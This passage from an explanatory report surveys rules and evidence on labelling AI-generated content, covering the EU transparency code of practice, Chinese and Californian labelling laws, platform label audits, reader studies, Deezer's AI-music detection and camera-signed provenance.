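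Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) turn this into more specific commitments in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They generally ask for two layers of marking because they concluded that no single technique meets all four requirements for most content.

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes |
| Text in a file such as a PDF | Yes | Yes, unless very short |
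| Plain text of more than 200 tokens | No | Yes |
| Plain text of fewer than 200 tokens | No | No |

The code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, says only C2PA fits the code's description.

Providers who sign the code must also offer a free tool that detects their marks. They can limit the detector for plain-text watermarks to verified users, such as journalists and researchers, because its results are less reliable. An ordinary reader of the council election story might therefore be unable to check it even if it carried a mark. Each provider's tool may recognise only that provider's marks, so a fact-checker might have to try dozens of tools. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, for example by sharing a detector or by adding a public signpost to the content showing which detector to use.

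The code requires providers to test their marks against paraphrasing, repeated translation, screenshots and deliberate removal. It sets no minimum success rate, and providers can rely on their own tests until there are accepted benchmarks. This is understandable while the technology is changing, but it means outsiders can't easily say that a weak watermark breaks the rules.

Signatories must also tell customers not to remove metadata marks. Cooley's *Second Draft of Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Published* (2026) objected that end users would very likely remove labels, perhaps just to use part of a picture in another work. Slaughter and May (2026) point out that it is unclear who is liable if someone strips a robust mark from a deepfake and spreads it.

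### The transition period and the signatories

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Freshfields' *The final Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). That deadline has just passed, so it is too early to know how many of them met it.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the provider half of the code and 219 had signed the deployer half, according to the European Commission (2026). There were 266 signatories in all, so 56 had signed both. The provider list includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which have all published weights. It doesn't include the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. They must still comply with Article 50(2) if they offer systems in the EU, but they have to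 show that their own methods are adequate.

Google signed with reservations, warning that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could make clear information harder to find (PPC Land, 2026).

### The dropped rule for open weights

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) would have required signatories that release open-weight models to build a watermark into the weights during training. The final code only encourages model developers to add watermarking at the level of the model. For systems and models under open-source licences, developers need only state in the documentation that users should not remove or alter metadata marks.

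The change was made because a duty to mark bare weights would have gone beyond Article 50, which, as Paul Weiss notes, applies to AI systems rather than models. After the second draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, had asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models.

The dropped rule would have done little against people who wanted to hide their use of AI. Even the first draft described the security of such a watermark as "inherently limited", because the key has to come with the model, at least implicitly. The experiments on Llama 2 showed that ordinary fine-tuning also weakens these watermarks. Dropping the rule probably matters more to small, honest companies that build products on downloaded models, because they now have to add their own watermark.

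If the small lab in the example case published only weights, Article 50(2) probably doesn't apply to it, but it may apply to the publisher. The Act also treats people as providers if they develop a system and put it into service under their own name for their own use. A publisher who combines the weights with other software to write his articles could arguably be a provider in this sense, and would then have to watermark his own text. An authority would have to discover the system before it could enforce that requirement.

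### China's labelling measures

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's rules, and place more duties on platforms than the EU's do. AI services must add visible or audible labels to content that could confuse the public. Text must carry a notice or symbol at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Services must also put a hidden label in file metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number for the content.

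Users who post generated content must declare it. The platform then checks the file and applies one of these labels:

| What the platform finds | What it tells the public |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declared AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but other signs of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

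This system can catch some content from downloaded models, because a platform can act on signs of AI generation even when nobody has marked the file. It is less effective when publishers run their own websites, because no separate platform checks the content. The measures also prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels and supplying tools to do so. But users can ask an AI service for content without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep records of this for at least six months.

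### California's 96-hour rule

California's AI Transparency Act requires a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. As far as feasible, the disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual item. California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the EU's provider working group, who describe the California and EU rules as aligned. However, the EU rules also cover text, which California's act leaves out, so the act could apply to a publisher's AI-generated picture but not to an AI-generated article.

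The act also requires a provider that licenses its system to oblige licensees by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the disclosure. Morgan Lewis explains that if the provider learns a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Morrison Foerster reports that the amendment of 30 September 2026 rewrote the duties concerning licensees. The version that lawmakers were considering in August shortened the deadline to 72 hours.

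Revocation can work well for a hosted system, because the provider can close the account. If the user has downloaded the weights, revocation changes only their legal position.

A developer that publishes an image generator under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence may have no contractual means of doing what the act demands. Apache 2.0 describes its copyright licence as irrevocable, and the MIT licence has no clause requiring users to preserve a disclosure. The developer could write a different licence with a revocation clause, but it would still have to find the people who disabled the disclosure.

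Disclosures can be very easy to disable. The original public code for Stable Diffusion added an invisible watermark in a separate step, which users could turn off by deleting a line of code. If licensees keep using a system after their license is revoked, public authorities can ask a court to order them to stop and to pay the authorities' legal costs. This is a serious threat to a company that sells a modified generator under its own name, but hardly any threat to an anonymous user at home.

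### How often platforms keep or show the marks

People usually see AI-generated content through a social network or search engine, which may not show the provider's mark. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a fake video to eight platforms. The video was made with OpenAI's Sora and carried C2PA metadata. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and they had to click on the description to find the notice. Later that year, the publication Indicator posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms and found that the platforms labelled only about 30% of them. Some platforms failed to label content from their own parent companies' AI tools.

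Both audits took place before the European and Californian duties applied, so the figures may have improved. PPC Land reports that YouTube moved its AI labels to more prominent positions in May 2026 and adds them automatically when it finds C2PA metadata or Google's SynthID watermark. The EU code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, but from 1 January 2027 California requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for standard provenance data and show it to users. They also must not knowingly strip it, as far as is technically feasible.

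A low labelling rate limits what readers can learn from the absence of a label. Suppose half the pictures on a platform are AI-generated and the platform labels 30% of those. Of every 100 pictures, 15 carry a label, and 35 of the remaining 85 are also AI-generated. The absence of a label therefore lowers the probability that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 41%.

### How labels change what readers believe

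Readers tend to treat an AI label as a warning about accuracy. In a 2024 study, Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants apparently assumed that AI had written all of a labelled article.

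Labels may have less effect on persuasion. In a study published in 2025, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and others nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. A label on the council election story might make readers doubt the website, but the story's arguments could still influence their votes.

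Labels can also make unlabelled content look more reliable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this in 2020 with fact-checkers' warnings on false headlines. Without warnings, participants considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, participants considered sharing 16.1% of those with a warning and 36.2% of those without. The warnings were about truth rather than AI origin, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI labels. But if a platform labels some AI pictures and misses most of them, users would be similarly tempted to assume that unlabelled pictures are real.

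Provenance records can also mislead readers into doubting honest content. In 2023, Feng and colleagues showed 595 people social media posts with provenance information. The information helped them distrust deceptive pictures and videos, but it also made them doubt honest ones when the record was incomplete or invalid. Ordinary editing can break a record, so software that warns of a broken record needs to explain that the break isn't evidence of fakery.

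### Deezer's labels without the maker's help

Deezer, a French music streaming service, labels AI-generated songs whether or not their makers say they used AI. Its detector checks new tracks for traces that widely used music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound. Since June 2025 the service has shown listeners a label on albums that contain such tracks. It also keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations.

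In November 2025 Deezer said it was receiving about 50,000 AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of all new tracks. They accounted for about 0.5% of listening, and the company judged up to 70% of those plays fraudulent, mostly generated by bots to collect royalties. People who upload songs for this purpose are unlikely to label them voluntarily. Listeners could not be relied on to identify them either, since 97% of the 9,000 people in a survey for Deezer failed to tell AI-generated songs from human ones.

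The method depends on the detector's accuracy. Deezer's researchers reported 99.8% accuracy in a laboratory test, but found that changes to the audio and unfamiliar generators could make the results much worse. The November figures imply about 97,000 other new tracks a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly label about 97 of them. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider detection that doesn't rely on marks mature enough to satisfy Article 50(2), and left it optional in the code.

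Deezer can enforce its labels because it controls what it recommends and pays for. A search engine could treat generated news similarly, though the text detector it used would make the errors described earlier. The publisher would still control its own website, but fewer readers might find it.

### Certifying human or camera-made content

Some organisations propose marking genuine content instead of AI content, because people who want to deceive won't keep an AI mark. A news photographer has reason to keep a signature that helps show his photographs are genuine. Leica sold the first camera with built-in C2PA signatures in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed photographs by default since 2025. From 2028, California will require makers of new cameras, phones and recorders to offer a record of a file's origin, switched on by default.

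The value of these signatures to readers depends on how common they become. Suppose 90% of the pictures on a site come from cameras and 10% from AI. If cameras sign 5% of the genuine pictures and those signatures survive, an unsigned picture has about a 10.5% chance of being AI-generated, barely above the original 10%. If they sign 95%, the chance rises to 69%. During the long period before most genuine pictures are signed, a signature can help show that a particular picture came from a camera, but readers have little reason to suspect the unsigned ones.

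Wide adoption would also harm some honest people. Someone with an old phone could find that nobody believes his photographs, and so could a witness to police violence who removes the metadata to protect himself. WITNESS listed privacy among its main concerns about the EU code's second draft. A camera also cannot distinguish a street from a high-quality screen displaying a generated picture of one.

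Text is much harder to certify, because no device can observe where a writer's words came from. Since 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has let authors put a "Human Authored" mark on their books, but the Guild relies mainly on the authors' word that they wrote the text themselves. Even a recording of every keystroke would not help much, since someone could type out a model's text by hand.

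A news organisation can at least sign an article to show that it stands behind the text. Readers could not tell from the signature whether AI wrote the article, but they could identify somebody with a reputation to lose and hold them responsible for mistakes. The publisher of the council election story could sign his article too, but he would need to use a name that readers had some reason to trust.
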